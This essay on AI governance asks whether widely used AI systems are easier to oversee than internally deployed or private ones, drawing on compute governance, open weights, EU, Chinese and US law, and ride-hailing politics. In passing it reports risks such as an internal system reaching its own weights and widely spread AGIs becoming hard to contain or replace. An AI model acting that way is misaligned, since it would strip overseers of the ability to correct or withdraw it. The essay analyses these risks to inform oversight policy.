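# Are AI systems in heavy public use easier to govern than isolated ones?

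## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

Governing an AI system means finding out what it does and, if it does harm, getting it changed, restricted or withdrawn. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, which is software that learns patterns from huge amounts of data and can do many tasks, such as answering questions, writing code or making pictures. Almost a billion people now use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Other systems have almost no users. A company may keep its newest model for its own staff, or a small group may run one on its own machines, and outsiders may not know about it.

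The claim that widely used AI systems are easier to govern than isolated ones is intuitive. It predates today's models and has two forms.

In the public-use form of the claim, a system becomes governable because many people use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the channels through which outsiders learn about a product on the market: its launch, user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and the attention of competitors. None of these exist for a system that stays inside a company. The paper adds that companies often improve a public product when a problem with it becomes visible. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defends a related idea, "iterative deployment", which Fortune (2025) described as releasing systems, learning from how people use them and then refining the safety measures. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment*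 that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". That is a claim about what a developer can learn from its users, and a developer can learn a great deal without any authority gaining power over the developer.

In the compute form, how governable a system is depends on how much computation ("compute") it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that data, algorithms and finished models are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can find and count them, and their owner can refuse to let someone use them. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. A large AI cluster in early 2024 held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. Lawmakers have drawn on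 both forms, and some rules take effect at a set number of users while others take effect at a set amount of compute.

### Training a model and running it

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets them. In the most expensive stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds of training then fit the model to its purpose, for instance by rewarding answers people prefer. The result is a file that its holder can copy like any other. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means feeding in a question and computing an answer from the finished weights.

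The unit for both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the number per second. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment of training text, and running the model takes about two per weight for each fragment. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. A reply of a thousand fragments would need about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>, one thirty-billionth as much.

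*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives two European markers for compute: 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP roughly indicates a general-purpose model, and above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk". A cluster that performs 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would pass the higher marker in about 28 hours at full speed, but real clusters do not sustain that speed.

Training a leading model therefore takes far more compute than answering one question, so running a model takes a lot of compute only when it is heavily used. At three billion replies a day, the model in the example would use as much compute every ten days as its training did. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that 90% of its workload was inference. But they add in a footnote, which matters for the claim, that this compute need not belong to one owner. If the weights are public, many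 people can each run a copy on their own hardware, so a model can be extremely popular without one large data centre behind it.

### Who holds the weights

The operator of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it runs, and can change the model or switch it off. Users send their questions over the internet, as they do with ChatGPT. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them.

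An isolated system is one that few or no people outside its maker use or know of. The main kind is the internally deployed system, the subject of Kwon and Casper's paper, which does real work but only within the organisation that built it. An isolated system can still be connected to the internet, and it may have permissions that no public product gets, such as starting training runs or editing experimental code. Companies also often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request.

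The categories of publicly used and isolated systems overlap. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for AI research or to maintain the company's core systems, whether or not customers can also use it. They argue that a narrower definition would leave out models that do safety-critical work inside the company and are also available outside it. So the public may know a chatbot well without knowing anything about what another copy of the same weights is doing in the developer's training pipeline.

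### Five steps from a problem to a remedy

Visibility is how well people outside the developer can tell that a system exists, what it can do and what it does. Controllability is how surely and how quickly an authority can get it changed, restricted or withdrawn. For an outside authority to stop a harmful behaviour, five things have to go right:

1. Someone outside notices the problem.
2. Someone identifies the operator of the system.
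3. An authority has power over that operator.
4. The system can be changed, in a way that cures the problem.
5. The change reaches every copy.

Visibility helps with the first two steps, while the other three depend on law, engineering and who holds the weights. All five must succeed, so their chances multiply. If each step succeeded four times in five (an invented figure), the whole chain would succeed about one time in three, and making the first step certain would raise that only to about two in five. The argument that everyone can see these systems is therefore weaker than it sounds, but it has some force because a problem that nobody notices never reaches the second step.

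The third step is awkward for hidden systems. An authority normally establishes that a system falls under its rules before demanding documents. Kwon and Casper point out that establishing this often requires facts, such as training compute, capabilities and uses, that the authority cannot demand until it has established its jurisdiction.

A willing operator does not guarantee the fourth step either. Switching a product off is technically simple, but removing one bad behaviour from it may not be. Developers train their models against known attacks, but attackers keep finding new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

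An operator can find and repair a fault without involving any authority. Public use may well make that more likely, and OpenAI's post supports this part of the public-use form of the claim. The operator still makes the decision, however.

### Four types of system

The table compares four types. Reach means how many people or organisations use a system, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. The scores are rough judgements, not measurements, and follow from the definitions.

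| Type of system | Reach | Compute | Does one operator control all copies? | Steps most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot with hundreds of millions of users | Very high | Very high, both to train and to run | Yes | 3 and 4 |
| Frontier model that only its developer uses | Very low | Very high to train; varies to run | Yes | 1, and therefore 3 |
| Open-weight model that many people have downloaded | High | Often high to train; modest for each running copy | No | 5, and 2 for private copies |
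| Small private model | Very low | Low | Usually | 1 and 2 |

Plenty of people will notice if the hosted chatbot misbehaves, its operator's name is on the product, and the operator can roll out a fix to everyone at once. A fix would not reach stolen copies of the model, but as of December 2025 no theft of a hosted chatbot's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. Legal authority is less certain, because the operator may be in another country or no law may apply. And if millions of people rely on the system for their work, an authority with the legal power to withdraw it may still hesitate to do so.

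A frontier model used only inside the company that developed it is almost the same as a public one, except that it has no public users. One operator holds the weights and can change them without asking any customer, although Kwon and Casper note that one internal system can split into several variants, each of which keeps changing. But no outsider is there to notice problems. On Kwon and Casper's reading of one bill before the US Congress, a company could run a highly capable internal system in breach of its duties for years, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it. The large amount of compute involved helps only partly with detection. Satellite images may reveal a data centre, but Sastry and colleagues concede that this does not identify the models inside it. Identifying them would require the data centre's owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines.

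Open weights reverse the pattern. Researchers can study an open-weight model more thoroughly than a hosted one, so the first step may go very well. The developer's name is usually public. But anyone could be running a particular copy, and no fix is sure to reach it. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain, and the developer cannot make anyone install an update.

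Neither form of the claim applies to a small private model, which has no users to complain and no data centre to find. Such models are getting easier to set up. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, which came with official instructions and compressed variants for people's own machines. Anyone can turn a public model like this into a private one by altering a copy and telling nobody. Sastry and colleagues accept that some small systems, such as specialised military ones, could pose major risks, and that governing them would take other tools. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing out of compute governance, partly to protect privacy.

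Comparing the hosted chatbot with the small private model would settle very little, because they differ in both reach and compute. Comparing the chatbot with the internal frontier model is a fairer test of the public-use form of the claim, because both need enormous training runs and each has a single operator. The two forms of the claim imply opposite conclusions about the internal model, which should be governable because of its compute under one form and ungovernable because of its lack of users under the other. The open-weight model tests a factor that neither form includes, which is whether anyone still controls all the copies.

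### Why hidden systems are under-recorded

"Easier to govern" is a comparison, so evidence about popular systems alone cannot establish it. A hundred cases in which a regulator forced a change to a famous chatbot would show that such changes are possible, but not that the same regulator would have done worse with an isolated system. Showing that requires cases involving both kinds of system, and the two kinds of case are not recorded in the same way.

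A public system leaves traces whether or not its maker wants it to. The public learns about an isolated one only through an accident with effects outside the company, a whistleblower, a later release, or the developer's decision to disclose. Some laws now require confidential reports on internal use, but these are summaries sent to officials. The AI company Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its staff widely used its model Mythos and that the model's hacking abilities had leapt before release, which is why Charnock and colleagues could cite both facts. What the public learns about isolated systems is probably skewed towards facts that companies are content to share and, through accidents, towards serious failures.

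The distortion can make public systems look worse than hidden ones, or no different from them. Suppose 100 problems occur in public systems and 100 in hidden ones. Outsiders notice 90 of the problems in public systems and 10 of those in hidden systems, and authorities fix 60% of the noticed problems in each group. A register of known problems would then list 90 public cases and 10 hidden ones, and a careless reader might conclude that public systems are nine times as troublesome. A more careful reader would compare the repair rates, find 60% for both, and conclude that public use makes no difference. Both readers would be wrong, because authorities would have fixed 54 of the 100 problems in public systems and only six of the 100 in hidden systems.

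## The arguments for and against, as theory

Long before any chatbot had hundreds of millions of users, people were arguing about whether a developer could hide an advanced AI system. Enough time has passed to check some of their predictions.

### Could someone build advanced AI in secret?

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that humanity give up research that could lead to machines more intelligent than people. The law professor John McGinnis replied in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that nobody could enforce such a ban. He argued that international institutions already could not verify that a country had stopped making nuclear weapons, even though a bomb requires substantial infrastructure, more resources than most non-state groups have, and relatively few technologies. He thought a ban on AI research would be harder to verify, because there were many possible routes to AI and he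 expected people to discover more. Institutions no richer than colleges were already doing the research, and he thought someone could do it in a garage. A government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the work was easy to carry out and the results would sell. He concluded that the United States should fund research into safe AI instead of regulating AI heavily.

The economist James Miller, in *Singularity Rising* (2012), also thought that AI was easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with very advanced AI, he inferred that most countries might break a treaty against developing AI because the risk of discovery would be so low. They would also be strongly tempted to break it. In a passage of the book that he posted to an online discussion,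 *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Miller wrote that the first country with an obedient superhuman AI could shut down its rivals' projects.

Sotala and Yampolskiy ask how much surveillance the world would need to police AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of fields). They answer the secrecy argument by saying that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even a fairly simple surveillance effort might notice. They also say themselves, citing McGinnis and Miller, that AGI is much harder to detect than nuclear technology. The two claims are compatible, since a project can be harder to detect than nuclear technology and still be too big to hide.

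The lawyer Matthew Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), gave a fuller account of why AI might escape regulators. The dangerous technologies of the twentieth century, such as nuclear power, needed expensive plants with workers on site, so regulators had little trouble finding out who was responsible and where. He named four features that make AI different:

- Discreetness: development needs little visible infrastructure.
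- Diffuseness: the people working on one component may be far away from each other.
- Discreteness: different teams can make the components at different times and places, without coordinating.
- Opacity: outsiders may be unable to see how the finished system works.

His example of diffuseness was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine people made nineteen changes to it. Their profiles listed at least four countries, and some listed no location.

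Scherer thought that the law could already deal with two of the features, discreteness and opacity. Courts could handle discreteness as they have long handled cars, by dividing liability among the makers of the parts. Legislators could reduce opacity by requiring companies to publish code or by rewarding those that do. He also proposed a certification scheme in which companies with certified systems would have limited liability, while the makers of uncertified ones would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless. This would give developers a reason to come forward, so regulators would have less searching to do. It would do little about a disaster too large for any payment to make up for, and he conceded that rules applied after the harm has happened may fail in such cases.

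He expected the most significant advances in AI to come from highly visible organisations that courts and regulators could easily identify, which would reduce the problems of discreetness and diffuseness. A single person could do AI work on a personal computer, but large companies had more money, more staff and economies of scale. Google had just paid $500 million for the British AI company DeepMind. He thought large organisations would be especially likely to lead if computing power turned out to be crucial. By one estimate he cited, the human brain performs about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, while a typical laptop of 2012 performed 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>. If advanced AI needed anything like the larger number, only governments and very large companies would have the machines for it.

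Large organisations have led AI development, as Scherer predicted, rather than people working in garages. By 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, only tens of organisations worldwide were working at the frontier, and the facilities they used could cost several billion dollars.

One of McGinnis's three conditions for human-level AI was that computers should match the capacity of the human brain, which he expected between 2025 and 2030 as chips steadily improved. Nearly everyone would then get that capacity at about the same time, because everyone can buy the better chips. He did not foresee how fast developers' demand for compute would grow. In the figures that Sastry and colleagues reproduce, the compute behind the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010. The compute that a fixed sum of money buys had been doubling about every two years. If both rates held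 for ten years, the largest runs would use about a million times as much compute, while a fixed sum would buy 32 times as much. Budgets would have to grow by a factor of about 30,000, which no developer working in a garage could afford.

The secrecy argument still applies to the systems that companies use internally. A regulator today can name the leading companies, as Scherer expected, but often cannot find out which systems they are running for themselves, as Kwon and Casper complain. McGinnis's claim about small resources was wrong about training a leading model, but it is much closer to the truth about running a finished one.

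### The argument from compute

Sastry and colleagues also compare AI with weapons but reach the opposite conclusion from McGinnis. Governments restrict access to nuclear materials, and an international convention covers the chemicals used to make chemical weapons. In each case the authorities control an ingredient because controlling the finished weapon would be harder or come too late. Sastry and colleagues propose advanced chips as the equivalent ingredient for AI because of four properties.

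Training clusters are detectable because they are large. The building around one can cover several football fields, and its owner has to obtain permits and an allocation of electricity. The paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Someone might hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, although nobody had yet demonstrated this with an AI supercomputer.

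Chips are excludable, meaning that a chip's owner can keep other people off it, including customers who rent time on it and even hackers, once someone notices the intrusion. A chip that is busy with one customer's work also cannot do another's at the same time. Neither is true of a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

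Chips are quantifiable, in the paper's sense, because an inspector can count them and look up each one's operations per second, memory and speed of data exchange with neighbouring chips. A rule can therefore set a clear threshold. Writing such a rule for skilled researchers would be much harder because nobody can look up their value.

The fourth property is supply-chain concentration. TSMC, the main maker of advanced chips, depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. With so few suppliers, an authority could in principle track chips from the factory, which is far easier than finding them once they have spread.

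Sastry and colleagues rate compute on these properties against the other ingredients of AI and against the finished product:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

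These ratings are judgements, and somebody else might move a "medium" up or down, but the contrast between the first column and the last is too large to depend on that. Compute scores high throughout. The trained model is hard to detect and quantify, and it scores high only on concentration, presumably because so few organisations can make a leading one. But the trained model can help someone write a virus or give someone bad medical advice. An authority with a perfect register of chips would know who could have trained a powerful model, but it would still have to find out what the model does and where the copies are.

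The argument also depends on AI continuing to need a great deal of compute. The paper covers only deep learning, the family of methods behind today's leading systems. It acknowledges that this choice biases it towards seeing compute as important, but defends the choice because deep learning dominates the field. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how a conceptual breakthrough might let people run advanced AI on far less hardware, at a time when cheap hardware is already widespread. That would make McGinnis's remark about the many routes to AI much more persuasive. Spreading training over many sites would also make it harder to detect, even if the total compute stayed the same.

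### How small one copy is

The power figures in the paper make the difference between training and running a model concrete. Sastry and colleagues mention an AI supercomputer, announced by Amazon's cloud business, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The chips come in servers of eight, and each server draws 10.2 kilowatts:

- 20,000 chips ÷ 8 chips per server = 2,500 servers
- 2,500 servers × 10.2 kW = 25,500 kW, or about 25 MW

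Networking, storage and cooling would add to this. A copy of a finished model that fits on one server draws 10.2 kW, 1/2,500 as much. At roughly a kilowatt per American household, that is about as much electricity as ten homes use, too little to stand out on an office building's power bill.

Some models need more than one server. Sastry and colleagues, writing about AI models in general, suggest that a single copy might need a few dozen chips. If that means 24 to 48 chips, the copy takes three to six servers and draws about 31 to 61 kW. The supercomputer still draws 400 to 800 times as much. Developers can also often compress a large model to run on more modest hardware.

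A popular hosted model is different because one operator has to serve every user. That takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres, so the model's popularity also shows up in its electricity consumption. Popularity does not have this effect if the copies are separate. Suppose 2,500 organisations each run an open-weight model on a single server of their own. Together they draw the same 25 MW as the supercomputer, but no site draws more than 10.2 kW. An inspector looking for large electricity users would find the hosted service but miss the 2,500 organisations.

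Sastry and colleagues write that it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running copies of a model, particularly after a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them. They argue that rules about deployment, meaning the use of a finished model, would therefore be inadequate against the most severe risks, and that governments would also need rules about development, when the compute is still in one place.

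The paper also argues that some risks are out of proportion to how widely people use a model, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a system by its reach. One person who designed a pathogen with a model's help could share the design with the whole world. A computer virus written with a model's help could spread across the internet even if the model had only one user. The paper adds that such risks may be more severe for a system inside an AI company, because without precautions the system could more easily get access to private code and its own weights. A rule that applied only above some number of users would miss these cases.

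### What public use adds

The argument that public use makes AI systems easier to govern depends on outside signals, not on compute. These signals, which Kwon and Casper list, include user reports and press coverage, and they reach a regulator whether or not the company wants to disclose anything.

Heavy use mainly helps people notice rare faults. If a fault appears in one reply out of ten million, a public service that gives three billion replies a day will produce it 300 times a day, while an internal system that gives three million will produce it about once every three days. Many people who see the fault will not recognise it or will not bother to report it. If only one in a hundred does, the company or the press will hear about the public fault three times a day, and the internal fault will be reported about once a year.

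However, reach multiplies the harm by the same factor. The public found the fault sooner because 300 people a day were running into it. That trade-off is reasonable if the fault is a wrong date or a rude answer, but terrible if a single occurrence could do irreversible damage. Some harms also never show up as a fault in any one conversation. For example, a model might slightly bias the advice it gives everybody without any user noticing.

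Kwon and Casper point to stability as a less obvious advantage of public products. Customers build software around a product and complain if it changes while they rely on it, so the developer releases distinct versions. A researcher who tests one of these versions learns about the system that other people are using. Developers face less pressure to keep an internal system stable. Engineers may regularly retrain a model on the company's own code and data and connect it to other models. An assessment from January could be out of date by March, even if each change looked minor.

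The paper's comparison of the two settings shows that outsiders have more ways of learning about a public system, but not how often they learn something important or act on it. The paper also mentions two comparisons that weaken the claim that public use itself makes AI systems easier to govern. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans and results before they can sell a drug. Neither arrangement relies on customers noticing problems. Isolated AI systems are hard to observe partly because few laws require anyone to give outsiders access, and a legislature could change that without adding any users.

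The other half of the argument concerns control. In a 2022 paper, the researcher Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for letting people use an AI system without handing it over. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what users can do with the system and stop them from removing the restrictions by altering the model or working out how it was built. Shevlane thought cloud services were the best way to do both, since users never hold the model's weights. The operator can then refuse a type of request or close a single account, as well as change or withdraw the whole model.

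This is a strong argument for hosted models over open-weight ones, but a much weaker one for public systems over isolated ones, because the control comes from hosting and doesn't depend on the number of users. A company that offers its model to ten customers through the cloud has as much control as one with a hundred million, and a company that keeps its model to itself has at least as much. Structured access also gives this control to the operator, so an authority benefits only if it can make the operator use it.

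### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating any new technology. Early on, society can change the technology easily but does not know enough about its effects to see why it should. By the time the effects are obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is expensive and slow. One of his examples was the car. A British Royal Commission in the early twentieth century thought its most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Before people understood what cars would do to cities and the air, they had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

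With reach in place of time, this is almost the same question as whether public AI systems are easier to govern than isolated ones. An isolated system is like the early car: its owner could easily change it tomorrow, but nobody outside has a reason to ask. Once a system has hundreds of millions of users, a great deal is known about its effects, but it has also become part of how people work. The argument that public use makes AI easier to govern relies on the knowledge that comes with wide use and leaves out the entrenchment that comes with it.

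A defender can reply that software is easier to change than roads. A government would have to rebuild cities to undo the motor car, whereas the operator of a hosted model can change it for every user overnight because they all share one copy. The operator can also release a system in stages and correct it between them. This fits Collingridge's own advice. He thought forecasting would never be good enough, so he recommended preferring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's iterative deployment is a version of the same idea.

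The reply works well for repairs that leave the product about as useful as before, but less well when the remedy is to take something away. A company that has replaced its translators with a chatbot cannot rehire them overnight, however quickly the operator can switch the chatbot off. So the technical side of the dilemma is much milder for a hosted model than it was for the car, but the social side may be just as bad. Open-weight models lack even the technical advantage.

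### Users who side with the company

Users' dependence on a platform can turn into political support for it. Scherer observes that rich companies have more influence than others in legislatures, agencies and courts, through lobbying and better lawyers. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen describe a different kind of influence, platform power, which comes from consumers. People who rely on a platform every day tend to see a threat to it as a threat to their own convenience, and politicians know this. The company can also contact these people directly to turn them against a proposed rule.

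This happened in New York in 2015, when the city wanted to limit the number of cars working for ride-hailing services. Uber added a feature to its app that showed users the long waits they could expect under the mayor's plan and invited them to write to the city. The city dropped the plan. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users can reach them just as directly, through a product that can also converse with them.

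How much the number of users matters depends on who suffers the harm. Suppose a system has *n* users, each of whom suffers harm *h* from using it and would lose *w* if an authority withdrew it. Withdrawal is worthwhile if *nh* is greater than *nw*, which is true whenever *h* is greater than *w*, however many users there are. Now suppose the harm falls on other people and has a fixed size *H*, as when one person uses the system to design a pathogen. Withdrawal is then worthwhile only if *H* is greater than *nw*, so each additional user weakens the case for it. An isolated system with the same *H* has very few users, so an authority that knew about it could withdraw it with little objection from anyone but its owner.

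The sum is crude because it treats all users as alike and leaves out remedies short of withdrawal. When such a remedy affects users only slightly, they have little reason to oppose it. Still, the sum shows that platform power should be strongest where a popular system endangers people who do not use it or do not realise that it harms them.

Culpepper and Thelen thought platform power could be overcome because users are also citizens. When a scandal makes people think about their privacy or elections instead of their next delivery, the company can no longer count on their support. In 2018, after more years of traffic and complaints about drivers' pay, New York City did limit the number of ride-hailing cars. Public use had first given Uber allies, but it later made the problems too obvious to ignore. This suggests that a popular system can delay a rule without preventing it. Three years is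 a long delay for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, and one city's experience with ride-hailing is not enough to predict how long a delay to expect.

### Systems spread through the economy

Sotala and Yampolskiy, who are concerned with more advanced systems than today's, warn that AGIs would be harder to contain if they were widely used. If AGI became powerful gradually, rather than within a few years or less, more AGIs would be distributed throughout the economy, making it harder to contain any that later became dangerous. They picture growing dependence rather than a takeover by force. A company might hand over countless small tasks that it needs every day, until its managers could no longer run the business without the system. Such systems would become steadily harder to replace, even if they stopped doing what people wanted.

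Their own survey contains a reply. A gradual spread gives people time to notice and correct mistakes, and they would not have that time if a single hidden project suddenly succeeded. But they warn that ten slow years could create a false sense of security, and that a breakthrough in hardware could then speed everything up. The time is useful only if somebody uses it to build the means of control while the systems are still easy to replace.

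A second reply is that "spread through the economy" can mean two things. A thousand companies may all use one hosted model, which its operator can still stop everywhere, or each may run its own copy, so that an authority has to deal with a thousand operators. The warning applies much more strongly to separate copies. It still applies to hosted models, because the economy would probably rely on several of them from competing operators, perhaps in different countries. An authority that switched off one might only send its users to another. Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that making some AGIs safe is not enough when others could still do great harm.

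## What legal texts take as the trigger for oversight

A legal trigger is the fact that brings a system under a rule. Lawmakers tend to choose facts they expect officials can establish, so existing triggers show what they considered usable, but not whether the laws work. The main triggers for AI so far are the number of users, whether the system is offered to the public, and the amount of training compute, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue.

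### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services such as social networks, shops and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the services that pass this threshold. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT was the first generative AI service subject to these duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

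The user numbers come from OpenAI, because the DSA obliges operators to publish them as six-month averages. Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT's search function had 41.3 million monthly users in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous period and just under the threshold. OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million in October 2025 (Agence Europe, *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*). The next figure, 159.1 million, was the latest when the Commission made its decision. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now lists 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

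Anyone could therefore see in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had far more than 45 million users, but the Commission took another ten months to act. It had to decide whether a chatbot was a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine, who advise organisations on technology policy, recall arguing in 2023 that web access would bring ChatGPT within this definition. The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it answers queries partly by searching the web.

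The Commission designated ChatGPT 45 months after its launch on 30 November 2022. For about 35 of those months, OpenAI had not published a user number above the threshold, and for the other ten the Commission was deciding on the category. The designation gave OpenAI four months to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that period ends in January 2027, a little over four years after the launch. The DSA already covered ChatGPT before the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that both the Commission and OpenAI had treated it as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024.

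Under the stricter tier, OpenAI must also assess and reduce the risks that its service creates through illegal content, and the risks to children, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Independent auditors must check this work every year. Approved researchers can request data to study the risks, and OpenAI must keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows. Business Standard reports that the Commission can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and shares supervision with the Irish regulator. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

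### How quickly the Commission has acted after designation

ChatGPT's designation is too recent to have produced any enforcement, but other services have been in the same tier since 2023. A list that the European Commission updated on 24 July 2026 gives the dates of its actions against each of them. By then it had fined three services:

| Service | Designation | Fine | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
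| X | April 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | 31 months |
| Temu | May 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | 24 months |
| AliExpress | April 2023 | €550 million, July 2026 | 39 months |

If OpenAI broke the rules and the Commission moved at the same pace as in these three cases, a fine would come between August 2028 and November 2029. This estimate is rough because three cases are very few, and some of the delay may come from the Commission learning to use a new law.

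A service can change much sooner than that if its operator gives way. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. Within two days TikTok had decided to suspend the reward functions, and in August 2024 it made binding commitments. A regulator with clear authority over a hosted service can evidently get results in days, although this case concerned one optional feature and not the whole product.

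### What the user count leaves out

OpenAI's figure of 185.6 million covers only users of the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people use ChatGPT through the chat interface, which does not necessarily search the web. Someone who asks about a rash may get an answer drawn entirely from the model's weights, and it is still unclear whether the stricter duties cover that answer. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but when the Commission designated Snapchat, it designated the social network and not the messaging service. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that chat could be included because the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and chat may well be such a system.

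The category of a service therefore matters as much as its size. A chatbot with 200 million European users but no web search might not fit any of the DSA's categories, while a much less popular one could immediately come under the strictest duties if it belonged to a large social network. *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, from Agence Europe, cites a Commission source who said the reasoning would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok in X. X had been in the top tier since 2023, so when the Commission opened an investigation covering Grok in January 2026, it did not have to count Grok's users first.

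An operator might be tempted to report a low number of users, but the Commission can use other information instead, according to the copy of the DSA's rules in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. It has done so for the pornography sites Pornhub and Stripchat, where its list gives its own findings rather than the operators' numbers. It found that Stripchat was below the threshold and ended its designation in May 2025, as the DSA requires once a service has spent a full year below 45 million users. A trigger based on reach therefore stops applying when enough people leave, even if the system itself has not changed.

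### An offer to the public

China's general rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, with no minimum number of users. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses the technology to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms.

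These measures draw the clearest legal distinction between public and isolated systems of any text discussed here. A Chinese company could train a frontier model and let thousands of its own engineers use it without having any obligations under the measures, although other laws, such as those on data and cybersecurity, would still apply. If it offered the same model to the Chinese public, the measures would immediately apply in full.

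China added rules in 2026 for human-like interaction services, such as AI companions. The draft that the regulator published for comment in December 2025 again covered services for the public, but it would also have required a security assessment once a provider reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A threshold far below 45 million users suits a product whose main danger is to the people who become attached to it, since that danger exists long before the product reaches that size.

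### Training compute, with revenue

The EU's AI Act uses training compute above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a marker for systemic risk. The developer of a model above that threshold must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, and the model's reach can be a reason to do so. The other criteria in Annex XIII of the act include the number of weights, the size of the training data and the results of capability tests. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the number of registered end-users also counts.

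California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cluster performing 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, running at full speed, would reach that number in about 12 days. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois' SB 315 use the same threshold. The RAISE Act's amended text includes any later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer in the total, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

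The New York act applies to a developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to pass the compute threshold. A rule based on users could not apply that early, because the model does not exist yet. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated, because developers keep learning to do more with less compute.

All three states reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This test reasonably spares small companies, but it can also spare the developer of an isolated system, because revenue usually comes from customers. Suppose a well-funded start-up trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, uses it only for its own research and sells nothing. Under the New York act it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to report serious safety incidents, but it does not have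 to publish a safety framework, register with the state or tell officials about the risks of its internal use. The act's main section on civil penalties also covers only large developers.

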